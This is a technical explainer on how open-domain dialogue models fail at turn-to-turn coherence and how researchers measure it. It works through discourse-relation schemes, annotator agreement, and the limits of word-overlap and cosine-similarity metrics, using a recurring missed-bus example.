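# Discourse coherence between adjacent turns in open-domain dialogue models: why it fails and how it is measured

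## Open-domain dialogue models and what it means for a reply to follow

An open-domain dialogue model is a computer system that converses on any subject, with no fixed task to complete. Developers can judge a task-oriented system, such as a program that books cinema tickets, by whether people get their tickets. Open-domain models have no such task, so researchers judge them mostly by the quality of their conversation, including its coherence, which means that its parts make sense together. The narrowest form of coherence is between two adjacent turns. A turn is what one speaker says before the other speaks, and two turns are adjacent when one directly follows the other. A reply is coherent with the previous turn when it follows from that turn in meaning.

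Suppose someone tells a chatbot "I missed the last bus home". The reply "You can sleep on our sofa" follows, although it repeats none of the words. The reply "My last home had a bus in the garden" repeats four of the six words but does not follow. A program can easily mistake the second reply for a good one because it shares so many words with the previous turn.

### How a model arrives at its next turn

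The turns before a reply are its context. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) sorts open-domain systems by how they produce a reply from its context. Retrieval systems pick an existing reply, generative systems compose a new one, and ensemble systems combine the two methods.

Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, built a retrieval system from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Their repository held pairs (p, r), each a post p and a comment r that some user had made on it. For a new message q, the system returned the comment whose pair had the highest score:

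score(q, (p, r)) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Φᵢ(q, (p, r))

Each Φᵢ is one measure of the match, such as the cosine similarity of two texts' vectors, and ωᵢ is its weight. Fast matching models first narrowed the repository to a set of candidates, further models scored those candidates, and a ranking model combined the scores. The top-ranked comment suited the message about 64% of the time. The comments are fluent because people wrote them, but each was originally a reply to a different message.

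From about 2015, many researchers turned to sequence-to-sequence models, which generate their own replies. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) used a recurrent neural network that reads the context one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It then generates the reply one token at a time, using each predicted token to predict the next. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, while beam search keeps several partial replies and chooses among them by probability. Vinyals and Le trained the network for open-domain conversation on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Because subtitles do not clearly mark who is speaking, they treated each sentence as a reply to the one before, even when the same character was still talking.

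The large pretrained chat models that came next also generate token by token, with far more text behind them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a model of the GPT-2 family on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains. DialoGPT treats context and reply as one string of tokens x₁ … x_N, of which the first m are the context S and the rest are the reply T. The probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

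p(T | S) = ∏ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), for n from m + 1 to N

Zhang and colleagues reported that DialoGPT's replies were rated close to those of humans in single-reply tests. *Alquist 4.0* (2021) describes a chatbot of the same name in which DialoGPT writes several candidate replies and a separate ranking model chooses one. One of the available rankers estimates how relevant a candidate is to its context. Another estimates its chance of getting the most upvotes, which a good joke can do even if it ignores the previous turn.

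Today's chatbots are instruction-tuned language models, which developers train first on general text and then on examples of requests answered well. They still generate the next turn token by token, but a developer can now set up the conversation with plain-language instructions. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) turned eight such models into open-domain chatbots by giving them the dialogue so far and a shared system prompt that called for natural, clear conversation. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to take one speaker's part and write five replies that differ in wording and meaning. Many replies can follow from one turn. "Where are you now?" and "Again?" follow from the turn about the missed bus as well as the reply about the sofa does, and a measure that counts only one reply as correct will reject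 the others.

Most of the classic findings about incoherent replies concern systems from before 2023. They are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

### Visible links and sense

Cohesion consists of visible links between stretches of language: repeated words, pronouns, and connectives such as "because" or "but". *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) quotes the linguists Halliday and Hasan's classic definition, that cohesion occurs where the interpretation of one element depends on another. In "I ran for the bus, but it left", the interpretation of "it" depends on "the bus".

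A text can be cohesive, with each sentence linked to the one before, and still make no sense. Yule's textbook chapter *Discourse analysis* gives an example paragraph in which a father buys a Lincoln, the police drive a red car, "that color" does not suit "her", and "she" consists of three letters. Yule also gives an example of the reverse, adapted from the linguist Henry Widdowson. A woman says "That's the telephone", a man answers "I'm in the bath", and she says "O.K." No visible link joins the turns, but the exchange is easy to understand.

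In *Widdowson's Use of Speech Act Theory in his Approach to Analyzing Discourse*, Davies sets out Widdowson's explanation that the turns are linked by the acts they perform. The woman asks the man to answer the phone, he gives a reason why he can't, and she agrees to answer it herself. Widdowson showed this by filling in what the speakers had left out, so that the man's turn becomes "No, I can't answer it because I'm in the bath". The sofa reply can be expanded in the same way: you can't get home tonight, so you can sleep on our sofa.

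Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, use a pair of examples to show that a cohesive link is not enough to make one sentence follow from another. John takes a train from Paris to Istanbul, and he likes spinach. Jane takes the same train, and she has to attend a conference. A pronoun links the sentences in both cases, but only the conference gives a reason for the journey. Jurafsky and Martin add that a reader may go to some effort to connect the spinach to the trip, perhaps by imagining a spinach shortage in France. A reader could make sense of the garden reply in the same way, by supposing the speaker means that the old bus would do as a bed. Yule concludes that coherence exists in people, not in words. If that is right, two careful judges can disagree about whether a reply follows because one is willing to imagine more than the other.

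Accounts differ on whether coherence requires cohesion. Under the linguist Tanya Reinhart's definition, which *CoheSentia* (2023) adopts, a coherent text must be cohesive, consistent and relevant. Reinhart counts connections in meaning between sentences as cohesion, not only visible links, so the telephone exchange need not be a counterexample. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "cohesion" means. In the narrow sense of visible links, cohesion is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence, but it is a useful clue because sentences on one topic tend to share vocabulary.

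Neural text generators made it easy to see that text can be cohesive without being logical. The 2021 paper *Improving Computer Generated Dialog with Auxiliary Loss Functions and Custom Evaluation Metrics* describes a network trained on US Supreme Court transcripts. The network's sample output addresses Justice Ginsburg, mentions the district court and reads smoothly, but makes no argument. More training data made the text more cohesive, but no amount of training made it logical. Far larger models have since overturned the finding about logic.

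### Two turns, a whole conversation, and the truth

Jurafsky and Martin distinguish local coherence, between neighbouring sentences, from global coherence, across the whole discourse. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that talk with a user, an agent is locally coherent if each of its turns logically follows from the messages before, and globally coherent if its turns together steer the conversation towards solving the user's problem. The benchmark combines the two in a single score, giving an agent 1 for neither, 2 for only one and 3 for both.

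Local coherence between adjacent turns does not guarantee global coherence across a dialogue. For example, a user says "I missed the last bus home", and the chatbot asks whether the driver left early. The user says no, they were late leaving their sister's. The chatbot asks what the sister does, and the user answers that she sells carpets. Each turn follows from the one before it, but the chatbot never asks how the user will get home.

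Social talk also contains turns that make sense despite having no link in content to anything earlier. In *Non-Topical Coherence in Social Talk*, Lưu and Malamud (2020) describe a phone call in which one speaker breaks off because of a mobile, then returns with "Alright so how was your day". In ten casual phone dialogues, totalling 2,719 utterances, they found 38 true new-topic utterances and could explain 31 of them by social motives, such as turning from talk of other people to the listener's own life. Only one person annotated the dialogues, so the count is rough, but it suggests that a measure requiring a link in content will wrongly flag some coherent turns, though not many.

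A reply can follow from the previous turn even if it is false or contradicts an earlier reply. When Vinyals and Le asked their model how many legs a spider has, it answered "three, i think", which is false but does answer the question. The model also said it was a lawyer when asked its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Each answer follows from its question, but the two contradict each other. Similarly, the sofa reply follows from the missed bus even though it is false coming from a chatbot, which has no sofa, and it would still follow if the chatbot had earlier claimed to own no furniture.

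*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) distinguishes contradicting facts outside the dialogue from contradicting what a speaker said in it. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) treats contradiction as a separate class of chatbot error. Its dataset consists of dialogues in which human writers deliberately made one speaker contradict an earlier statement.

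Evaluation schemes differ in whether they separate replies that fail to follow from replies with other faults. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had people label every chatbot turn, with separate labels for ignoring what the user just said, bringing in unrelated information, contradicting oneself, contradicting the user and getting a fact wrong. In MEDAL, by contrast, the label "incoherent" covers both self-contradiction and statements that do not follow from the context, so its rate does not measure only replies that fail to follow. The coherence prompt in *Model vs. User* (2026) also covers grammar and fluency, and a short, well-formed reply qualifies for its top band of 85 to 100. The garden reply might score well there, but it would do worse on the five-point scale in *Style Amnesia* (2025), where a score of 2 describes replies that catch a keyword but miss the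 point.

### When one turn calls for another

The simplest way for a reply to follow is to complete an adjacency pair, which the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks describe in *Opening up Closings*. Examples are a question and its answer, two greetings, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. An adjacency pair consists of two adjacent utterances by different speakers, in a fixed order, and the type of the first limits what can complete the pair. Once the listener can recognise the first part, its speaker should stop and the listener should supply a matching second part. "Do you need a bed for the night?" calls for a yes or a no. "Beds are expensive" shares a word with it but leaves the offer unanswered.

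In real conversation, the answer to a request can come much later. Schegloff's *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction* analyses a phone call in which a teenager, Bonnie, asks her on-and-off boyfriend Jim to lend her a gun. He agrees about eighty transcript lines later, after they discuss which gun she wants, why, and her pantomime for drama class. The topic shifts, but the request connects the whole stretch, and Schegloff concludes that a sequence of actions can make talk coherent independently of its topic. A good reply to a question therefore need not be an answer. For example, "Are you all right with cats?" is a coherent reply to "Can I stay at yours?"

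A reply can also answer a question indirectly. In an example from Yule, Carol asks Lara whether she is coming to the party, and Lara says she has an exam tomorrow. Carol understands this as "no" because she knows that people usually study the night before an exam. A program that checks only for a yes or a no would miss the answer.

Many turns in open-domain talk call for no particular type of reply. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Weibo post about watching the Hawaiian sunset with a big glass of wine. Other users ask how long the writer is staying, beg to come along next time, or complain that they are still in the lab writing code, and all of these replies fit. A reply to an open statement like this, or like "I missed the last bus home", follows from it through a relation of meaning. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a large annotated collection of text, sorts these relations into contingency,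 comparison, expansion and temporal relations.

### The statistics behind the evidence

Studies that test a measure of coherence report a handful of figures.

- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. It flatters a lazy measure: if nine replies in ten follow, a program that passes everything is 90% accurate.
- F1 looks at one class, such as the replies that fail. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really do fail, recall is the share of failing replies that the measure flags, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program that passes everything scores zero.
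- Correlation with human ratings runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely a measure's scores rise and fall with people's. It matters whether each data point is a reply or a whole system. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's Meena, the sensibleness of a chatbot's replies tracked its human-likeness almost perfectly, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.99, but each point was the average for one chatbot or for humans. Averages can line up while judgements of single replies go wrong.
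- Chance-corrected agreement shows how far raters agree beyond luck. Cohen's kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce. Two raters who each pass 90% of replies, and agree on 90% of them, have a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters and for graded scales. It can look harsh when almost every rating is high: Mendonça and colleagues report an alpha of 0.26 for ratings in which 98% of dialogues scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

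Any of these figures can be high on a test where the bad replies are easy to spot, such as off-topic ones. A harder test is whether a measure can tell if a reply follows from the previous turn or only resembles it.

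## The four classes of relation and how they hold between speakers

The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators marked the discourse relations between clauses and sentences. Each relation joins two stretches of text, Arg1 and Arg2. When these are separate sentences, Arg1 is the earlier one, so in a conversation the previous turn is Arg1 and the reply is Arg2. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual* (Webber, Prasad and colleagues) defines four classes of relation by how the situations in the two arguments bear on each other, and divides each class into narrower types.

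### One reply for each class

A contingency relation holds when one argument gives the reason, explanation or justification for the other. If one speaker says "I missed the last bus home" and the other replies "You'll need a taxi", the first turn is the cause and the second is the effect. This subtype is called result, and "so" fits between the turns. If the reply is "You stayed for one more drink", the effect comes before its cause. This subtype is called reason, and "because" fits between the turns. The class also includes conditions ("if", "unless") and purposes ("in order to").

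"So" also fits the sofa reply, but here the missed bus is someone's reason for offering the sofa, not the cause of its being available. Webber and colleagues have a separate label for reasons that explain why a speaker makes an offer, a demand or some other speech act. They have another for evidence for a belief, as in the reply "You must have left after midnight". Missing the bus is a good reason to think that someone left late, though it didn't make them leave late.

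A comparison relation highlights a difference or a similarity, including a difference between what one would expect and what is the case. If one speaker says "I missed the last bus," the reply "The trains run until two" can begin with "but" and is a concession, because it cancels the expectation that the first speaker is stuck. A contrast needs at least two differences and no cancelled expectation. The reply "I caught mine" is a contrast because both the person and the outcome differ, while "I missed mine too" is a similarity.

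Annotators had trouble telling contrast from concession, so Webber and colleagues adopted a rule that a relation is a concession if a paraphrase with "although" works, even if the relation also fits the definition of contrast. Contrast made up about 75% of the contrasts and concessions marked by a connective in the treebank's second version, but 22% in the third, although the articles were the same.

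Expansion, the most loosely defined of the four classes, covers relations that move the discourse's narrative or exposition forward. The reply "You missed it by an hour" can be linked to the previous turn with "in fact", because both turns describe the same event and the reply gives more detail. Other expansions give an instance ("for example"), restate the point ("in other words") or replace one alternative with another ("instead").

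A temporal relation places two situations in time, either overlapping or one after the other. The reply "You rang me from the bus stop" can begin with "then", and it would be natural between two friends piecing together the night before.

Inserting a connective is a useful test, but one connective can signal several relations. "Then" can mean "next", but in "Then you can sleep on our sofa" it means "in that case". "And" is even less informative. *Annotating Shallow Discourse Relations in Twitter Conversations* (Scheffler, Aktaş and colleagues, 2019) reports people using it to join remarks with no strong link in meaning, as in a tweet where the writer wishes someone a happy new year and looks forward to their next visit to the UK.

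### When there is no connective

A relation is explicit when a connective marks it and implicit when the reader has to infer it. None of the replies above contains a connective, so their relations are all implicit.

*The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007) describes how annotators found such relations. They read each pair of adjacent sentences in a paragraph, decided whether they could infer a relation, and inserted the connective that best expressed it. Prasad and colleagues chose this method to get reliable annotations without training people to reason about abstract categories.

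In the third version of the treebank, implicit relations are more than twice as common as explicit ones between sentences (15,544 to 7,330), but explicit relations are more common within sentences (16,905 to 6,188). If turns behave like separate sentences, a program that looks only for connectives will miss most of the relations between them.

Sometimes no connective fits because other words already express the relation. The reply "The reason is that you stayed for one more drink" is coherent, but adding "because" would express the causal relation twice.

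"The last bus home is red" makes no sense with "so", "because", "in fact" or "then", and "but" works only as a joke, if the speaker pretends that "missed" meant "failed to see". The reply adds a fact about the bus that has no bearing on missing it. Prasad and colleagues label such pairs EntRel, short for entity relation, meaning that the second sentence only gives further description of something in the first. The garden reply, "My last home had a bus in the garden", is about a different bus, so its label would be NoRel, for no relation.

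EntRel is common in newspapers, accounting for 5,172 of the 29,818 annotated pairs that cross a sentence boundary in the third version, or about one in six. NoRel accounts for only 283. In one of Prasad and colleagues' examples, the first sentence says that Hale Milgrim has become president of Capitol Records, and the next names the man he succeeds. That detail is probably useful to a reader of business news, whereas the colour of the bus is much less useful to someone stranded in town.

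EntRel also covers sentences that use "this" or "that" to refer to an event just mentioned. If a speaker says they missed the last bus home, "That's rotten luck" and "The last bus home is red" would both be labeled EntRel, but only the first is a sensible reply, so the label doesn't show whether a reply follows from the previous turn.

### From newspapers to conversation

The articles in the treebank contain few exchanges between speakers, and the four classes do not cover the most obvious link between two turns, that of a question and its answer. Webber and colleagues added a label for this link, hypophora, in the third version. It stands outside the four classes and applies only 146 times in the corpus. Like EntRel, it involves no connective. If someone asks "Do you need a bed for the night?" and the answer is "Yes", neither "so" nor "but" fits between the turns, so the connective test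 rejects some coherent replies.

Researchers have had to change the scheme to annotate speech. *Annotation of Discourse Relations for Conversational Spoken Dialogs* (2010) adapts it to Italian calls to a computer help desk. According to *Annotating Discourse Relations in Spoken Language* (Rehbein, Scholman and Demberg), the most important change was adding relations that involve speech acts. The third version of the treebank also includes these relations, but they are rare in annotated text. *GDTB* (2024), which applies the scheme to a range of genres, merges them into the basic subtypes, so the sofa reply is an ordinary result under that scheme.

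Rehbein and colleagues applied the treebank's scheme to Irish phone calls and broadcast interviews. In the phone calls they counted 12.6 implicit relations per 100 units of speech, compared with 32.3 per 100 sentences in the treebank's news articles. They did not annotate implicit relations between different speakers, such as the link between "I missed the last bus home" and "You can sleep on our sofa". The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people leave less to be inferred on the phone, though they may well do so.

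Scheffler and colleagues' Twitter study has a similar gap. They annotated explicit relations in 185 threads, but only where both arguments were in the same tweet or in one person's continued message. Contingency made up 28.0% of these relations, against 18.7% of the explicit relations in the newspaper articles. Comparison and temporal relations were less common in the tweets, and expansion made up about a third of the relations in both. They also saw replies that began with a connective and related to someone else's tweet, but left those for later work.

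Lưu and Malamud added the missing annotations of links between speakers in ten Irish phone calls from Rehbein and colleagues' collection. They added only 10 implicit relations from the treebank's scheme, compared with 291 links between a request for information and its reply, and 487 feedback links, in which a reply shows how the hearer has taken something. For example, one speaker suggests that a couple could adopt, and the other says "I know".

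The 10 is probably an undercount, because the annotator marked only one relation per pair. A reply that both acknowledged a remark and drew a conclusion from it might have been recorded only as feedback. Even so, the gap is so wide that the four classes seem to account for only a small part of what connects one speaker's turn to another's.

### An inventory with room for two speakers

Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, developed by Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides, includes relations between different speakers' turns. Asher and Lascarides, as quoted by Lưu and Malamud, define a discourse as coherent when every proposition, question and request in it is meaningfully connected to another part, so that the whole forms a single structure, and every pronoun or similar expression has something to refer to. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, by contrast, annotators label each relation separately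 and do not specify a structure for the whole text.

Many of the theory's relations have rough counterparts in the treebank. Explanation resembles reason, narration resembles temporal order, and result and contrast have the same names in both. Others belong more naturally to conversation:

- A question-answer pair joins a question to its answer.
- An acknowledgement shows that the hearer has taken something in, such as "Okay" after "I missed the last bus home".
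- A clarification question queries what the other person said, such as "The last bus?"
- A comment gives an opinion of it, such as "That's rotten luck".

The four classes relate one situation to another, so they leave out replies that check what the previous speaker said. If one speaker mentions missing a bus and the other replies "The last bus?", the reply describes no situation that could be the cause, contrast or sequel of missing it.

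López Cortez and Jacobs (2023), in *The distribution of discourse relations within and across turns in spontaneous conversation*, tested this inventory on 19 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between two strangers on a set topic such as childcare. They took 11 of the 16 labels from an earlier project on conversations between players of a game and added "other". The annotators were 114 students, with one team per conversation, who labelled 464 pairs of segments of talk, most about a clause long. The segments in a pair came from a single turn, from adjacent turns by different speakers, or from two turns by the same speaker with one turn in between. The students saw two turns of context on either side, and they could choose several labels or reject a pair as unrelated.

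López Cortez and Jacobs found that acknowledgements, clarification questions, comments and question-answer pairs were more likely across speakers than within one speaker's talk, while continuations, elaborations, explanations and narrations were more likely within one speaker's talk. This pattern is rough because it comes from what they call an informal evaluation of a regression model, but it agrees with Lưu and Malamud's counts. The relations that join speakers are largely missing from the treebank's classes.

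### How far annotators agree

Chance-corrected agreement among the students was between 0.18 and 0.36, depending on the measure. The highest figure comes from counting two annotators as agreeing when they chose at least one label in common. They did so 43% of the time, against 11% expected by chance, which gives (0.43 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.36. Another measure uses the same 43% but estimates chance agreement at 21% from random samples of the labels, which lowers the corrected agreement to 0.27.

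Other studies report much better agreement. Rehbein and colleagues' two trained coders gave the same detailed label to 84.6% of 175 relations, with a kappa of 0.80. In Scheffler and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on the class of 88% of the relations that both had found. But both studies measured agreement on explicit relations, where a word such as "because" signals the relation. The students had to judge pairs such as "We live in the Saginaw area" and "Saginaw?", which have no connective to signal it.

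Replies to another speaker were not the hardest pairs for the students to label. Teams chose an average of 8.16 labels for a pair within a single turn and 6.51 for a pair that crossed speakers. In a poll afterwards, 32 of 35 students said the labels were best suited to pairs that crossed speakers. López Cortez and Jacobs note that the extra labels within a turn could mean either that the students were less certain or that more relations held there, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

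Low agreement limits any measure built on such labels. If two people often label the same pair differently, a program that perfectly copies one of them will score poorly against the other, so a low score is weak evidence that the program is at fault. López Cortez and Jacobs trained a simple classifier on the students' labels, and its F1 was 0.19 when it had to predict each annotator's choices. But 76% of the time its top guess was among the labels that at least one annotator had picked. That standard is generous, because several students who can each pick more than one label will together cover a good part of the twelve labels.

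Some of the disagreement is reasonable. "I missed mine too" both points out a similarity and expresses sympathy, so two careful annotators could label it differently. Researchers can collect labels from several people for each pair and compare a program's output with the full distribution of their answers, or they can use broader categories. In Scheffler and colleagues' study, agreement rose from 76% on the most detailed labels to 88% on the four classes. But broad classes rule out less, and a generous annotator can count almost any remark on the same subject as an expansion.

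For judging a chatbot, it matters more whether any relation holds than which one it is. Annotators may disagree about whether the sofa reply is a result or a comment and still agree that it follows. López Cortez and Jacobs let their students reject unrelated pairs but do not report how well the students agreed on the rejections. All the pairs came from real conversations, in which people mostly make sense to each other. The agreement figures therefore don't show how reliably people would pick out a reply that doesn't follow, like the one about the bus in the garden.

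### Choosing a reply by its relation

A chatbot can also use relations to decide what to say next. In *SlugBot* (2019), Bowden, Cui and colleagues describe a system they entered in the 2018 Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for open-domain chatbots that can keep a conversation going for at least 20 minutes. They write that other retrieval chatbots looked for replies whose words or vectors were similar to an earlier utterance. They designed SlugBot to search by a discourse relation from the treebank's four classes, a dialogue act (what a turn does, such as asking or giving an opinion) and the people, places and things mentioned, an approach they call the Discourse Relation Dialogue Model.

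Their main example is a conversation about a trip to Paris. The user plans to see the Eiffel Tower, which SlugBot recognises as a point of interest. SlugBot uses its database of linked facts, which has more than 100 million entities, to find another sight in the same city and asks, "Are you also going to check out the Louvre". Bowden and colleagues describe this as a comparison in the form of a yes-no question. When the user doesn't know, SlugBot follows a link from the Louvre to its artworks and recommends the Mona Lisa, which they describe as an expansion in the form of an opinion. A link from the painting to its painter then leads to a question about other works by Leonardo da Vinci.

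The conversation reads smoothly, but the labels fit the treebank's definitions loosely. In the treebank, a comparison highlights a difference or similarity between two situations. The question about the Louvre, labeled a comparison, suggests one more sight to visit, and "also" normally signals conjunction, a type of expansion. SlugBot seems to use "comparison" for moving from one item to another of the same kind. The expansion joins the Mona Lisa to the Louvre, which SlugBot had brought up. That label does not describe the reply's opening, "Well, I would think about it", which is the part that responds to the user's "I don't know".

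Bowden and colleagues use the other two classes mainly within SlugBot's own talk. Contingency relations link its opinions to the reasons for them, and temporal relations order the events in its stories. This matches what López Cortez and Jacobs later found in human conversation, where explanations and narrations are more common within one speaker's talk than across speakers.

SlugBot again used similarity in its last step, when a ranking formula chose among replies that several parts of the system could each propose. Each candidate started with a confidence of 0.6. Sharing words and entities with the context could raise the score, while repetition, excessive length and leaving the current activity, such as a game, lowered it. The formula has no term for the discourse relation, so a well-related reply that shared few words with the context could rank below one that shared many.

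Bowden and colleagues report no test of their model against selection by similarity, only average user ratings for four groups of modules over four weeks. The retrieval group, where the relations were meant to guide the search, averaged 3.08, the lowest of the four. The group that tells stories, plays games and offers trivia averaged 3.58, the highest. These averages don't show that choosing by relation was a bad idea, because the groups did different jobs. Retrieval had to answer whatever the user brought up, while a game keeps the conversation on topics the designers have prepared. A test of whether relations help would need both methods to choose from the same candidate replies in the same conversations, with people judging which choices follow from the user's last turn.

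## Word overlap and similarity, and what they miss

SlugBot's final ranking favoured replies that shared words with the conversation, and much automatic evaluation has relied on the same idea. Researchers apply it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some compare a model's reply with a reference reply that a person gave in the same context, which underrates good replies that differ from the reference. Others compare the reply with the context and call the result coherence, but this method overrates bad replies that resemble the previous turn.

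### Closeness to a reference reply

Most reference-based scores come from machine translation and text summarisation. The best known, BLEU, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Write h(k, x) for the number of times the n-gram k occurs in a text x. The n-gram precision of a reply c against a reference r is

Pₙ = Σₖ min(h(k, c), h(k, r)) / Σₖ h(k, c)

This is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Taking the minimum prevents a reply from scoring well by repeating one matching word. BLEU-N combines the precisions for every length up to N:

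BLEU-N = b · exp(Σₙ βₙ log Pₙ), for n from 1 to N

The weights βₙ are usually equal, so the exponential is a geometric mean. N is usually 4, and b penalizes replies shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference reply to "I missed the last bus home" is "You can sleep on our sofa", and a chatbot says "You can stay on our sofa". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five word pairs and one of its four triples. No run of four words matches, so BLEU-4 is zero, though many programs add a small constant to avoid exact zeros. If the chatbot says "You can't sleep on our sofa", the precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and BLEU-4 is 0.54. The refusal scores far higher than the same offer in other words. "So you had to walk?" is also a sensible reply, but it shares only "you" with the reference and scores zero.

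Other scores match more loosely. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes an F1 from its length. METEOR also matches word stems, synonyms and paraphrases. Others use embeddings, vectors that represent words based on the words that tend to appear near them. The embedding average compares the mean word vectors of the two texts. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, using vectors from the language model BERT that depend on the surrounding sentence. Any of these scores might still be high when a reply has "stay" where the reference has "sleep", but they all rely on the assumption that a good reply resembles the reference.

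*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how word overlap can fail as a measure of quality. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

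To test how well word-overlap and embedding scores match human judgment, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how well replies suited their context, then dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest. The replies came from Twitter chat and from technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system, with 20 contexts per source and five replies per context. On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.36, compared with 0.34 for BLEU-4 and 0.23 for the embedding average. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95.

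With 100 replies per source, the true correlation behind that 0.23 could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.41, so the order of the scores means little. The gap from 0.95 is much harder to explain by sampling error. The figure for BLEU-4 overstates how well it works, because only four replies scored above one in a billion. The rest got their tiny scores from smoothing, which made BLEU-4 a noisy copy of BLEU-2.

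The same study shows how such scores can mislead when they aren't checked against human ratings. On the Ubuntu data, one retrieval model had an embedding average of 0.650 and a simpler one 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The score had no significant correlation with the volunteers' ratings on this data, so even a difference well outside the margin of error is not good evidence that the first model gave better responses.

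More recent results are similar. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, had people rate 1,800 replies from three collections of open-domain dialogue. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings at 0.15 to 0.35. The ratings averaged naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, so they do not measure coherence alone.

### Closeness to the context

Comparison with the context needs no reference reply, and it at least takes account of the turn that the reply should follow. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

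cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² · √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest vector for a text lists how often each word occurs in it. "I missed the last bus home" and "The last bus home is red" each have six different words and share four, so their cosine is 4 / (√6 · √6), or 0.67. "So you had to walk?" shares no words with "I missed the last bus home", so their cosine is 0.

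| Reply to "I missed the last bus home" | Words shared | Cosine | Follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last bus home is red | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | No |
| My last home had a bus in the garden | 4 of 9 | 0.54 | No |
| I missed mine too | 2 of 4 | 0.41 | Yes |
| You can sleep on our sofa | 0 of 6 | 0 | Yes |
| So you had to walk? | 0 of 5 | 0 | Yes |

Word overlap ranks the replies backwards. Embeddings would reduce the error, since "So you had to walk?" would probably score above zero because "walk" is related to "bus" and "home". But the reply about the red bus would still have an advantage because it repeats several words, which add identical vectors to both sides of the comparison.

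Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, measured coherence with a cosine of this kind. They used GloVe word vectors, which are built from how often words occur near each other. They summed the vectors for the context and for the reply, leaving out very common words, names and punctuation, and took the cosine of the two sums. They used this score as a training signal and to filter film subtitles, keeping only exchanges that scored at least 0.68.

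Their examples, sorted by score, show what the measure picks up. Replies above 0.9 repeat a word from the context. When someone tells Catherine that she is so selfish, the reply is "you've always been selfish", which follows well. Replies between 0.4 and 0.6 are mostly vague, such as "oh, uh, don't worry". Below 0.4, one speaker has let something go and the other replies "it's all water under the bridge". This reply is as good as any on the list, but the idiom's words have little to do with letting go. In the same band, someone offers a seat in a theatre and the reply is "come on. look at her hair", where the low score is probably right.

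Xu and colleagues trained a standard model on the filtered subtitles, and its replies had an average coherence score of 0.76, compared with 0.29 when it was trained on the unfiltered ones. They had used the same score to filter the data, and nobody rated the replies. They planned to add a human evaluation and to replace cosine similarity with a model trained to tell coherent replies from incoherent ones.

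Researchers still use this method with newer vectors than GloVe. *CML-Bench* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures "dialogue coherence" in film scripts partly by the mean cosine between adjacent turns, using vectors from Google's Gemma model. Excerpts from 100 highly rated films averaged 0.85. Scripts by each of eleven language models averaged higher, between 0.86 and 0.89, when the prompt gave detailed instructions about dialogue and plot.

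People who read a sample of the scripts also preferred the dialogue in the instructed models' versions, and Zheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between their benchmark's overall scores and human ratings. But the instructed scripts did much better than the uninstructed ones on both the benchmark and the human ratings, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among the eleven models without the instructions, the rank correlation between the dialogue scores and people's dialogue ratings works out at about 0.06. The 0.80 is therefore poor evidence for the cosine, although the 0.06 is not a clean test of it, because the dialogue score combines the cosine with two other measures and some scripts scored near zero because of faulty structure.

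*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses word association instead of cosine similarity, estimating the coherence of consecutive outputs from how strongly their words tend to occur together. It also warns that scores based on matching words can miss paraphrases, while embedding scores may smooth over small differences. Such differences can determine whether a reply follows from the previous turn.

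### Why cause, contrast and time order need not look like closeness

Two possible replies to the missed bus are "So you can't get home tonight" and "So you can get home tonight". Only the first reply makes sense as a conclusion, but each shares one word with the turn it answers, so word overlap gives them the same score, and embeddings are likely to put them close together.

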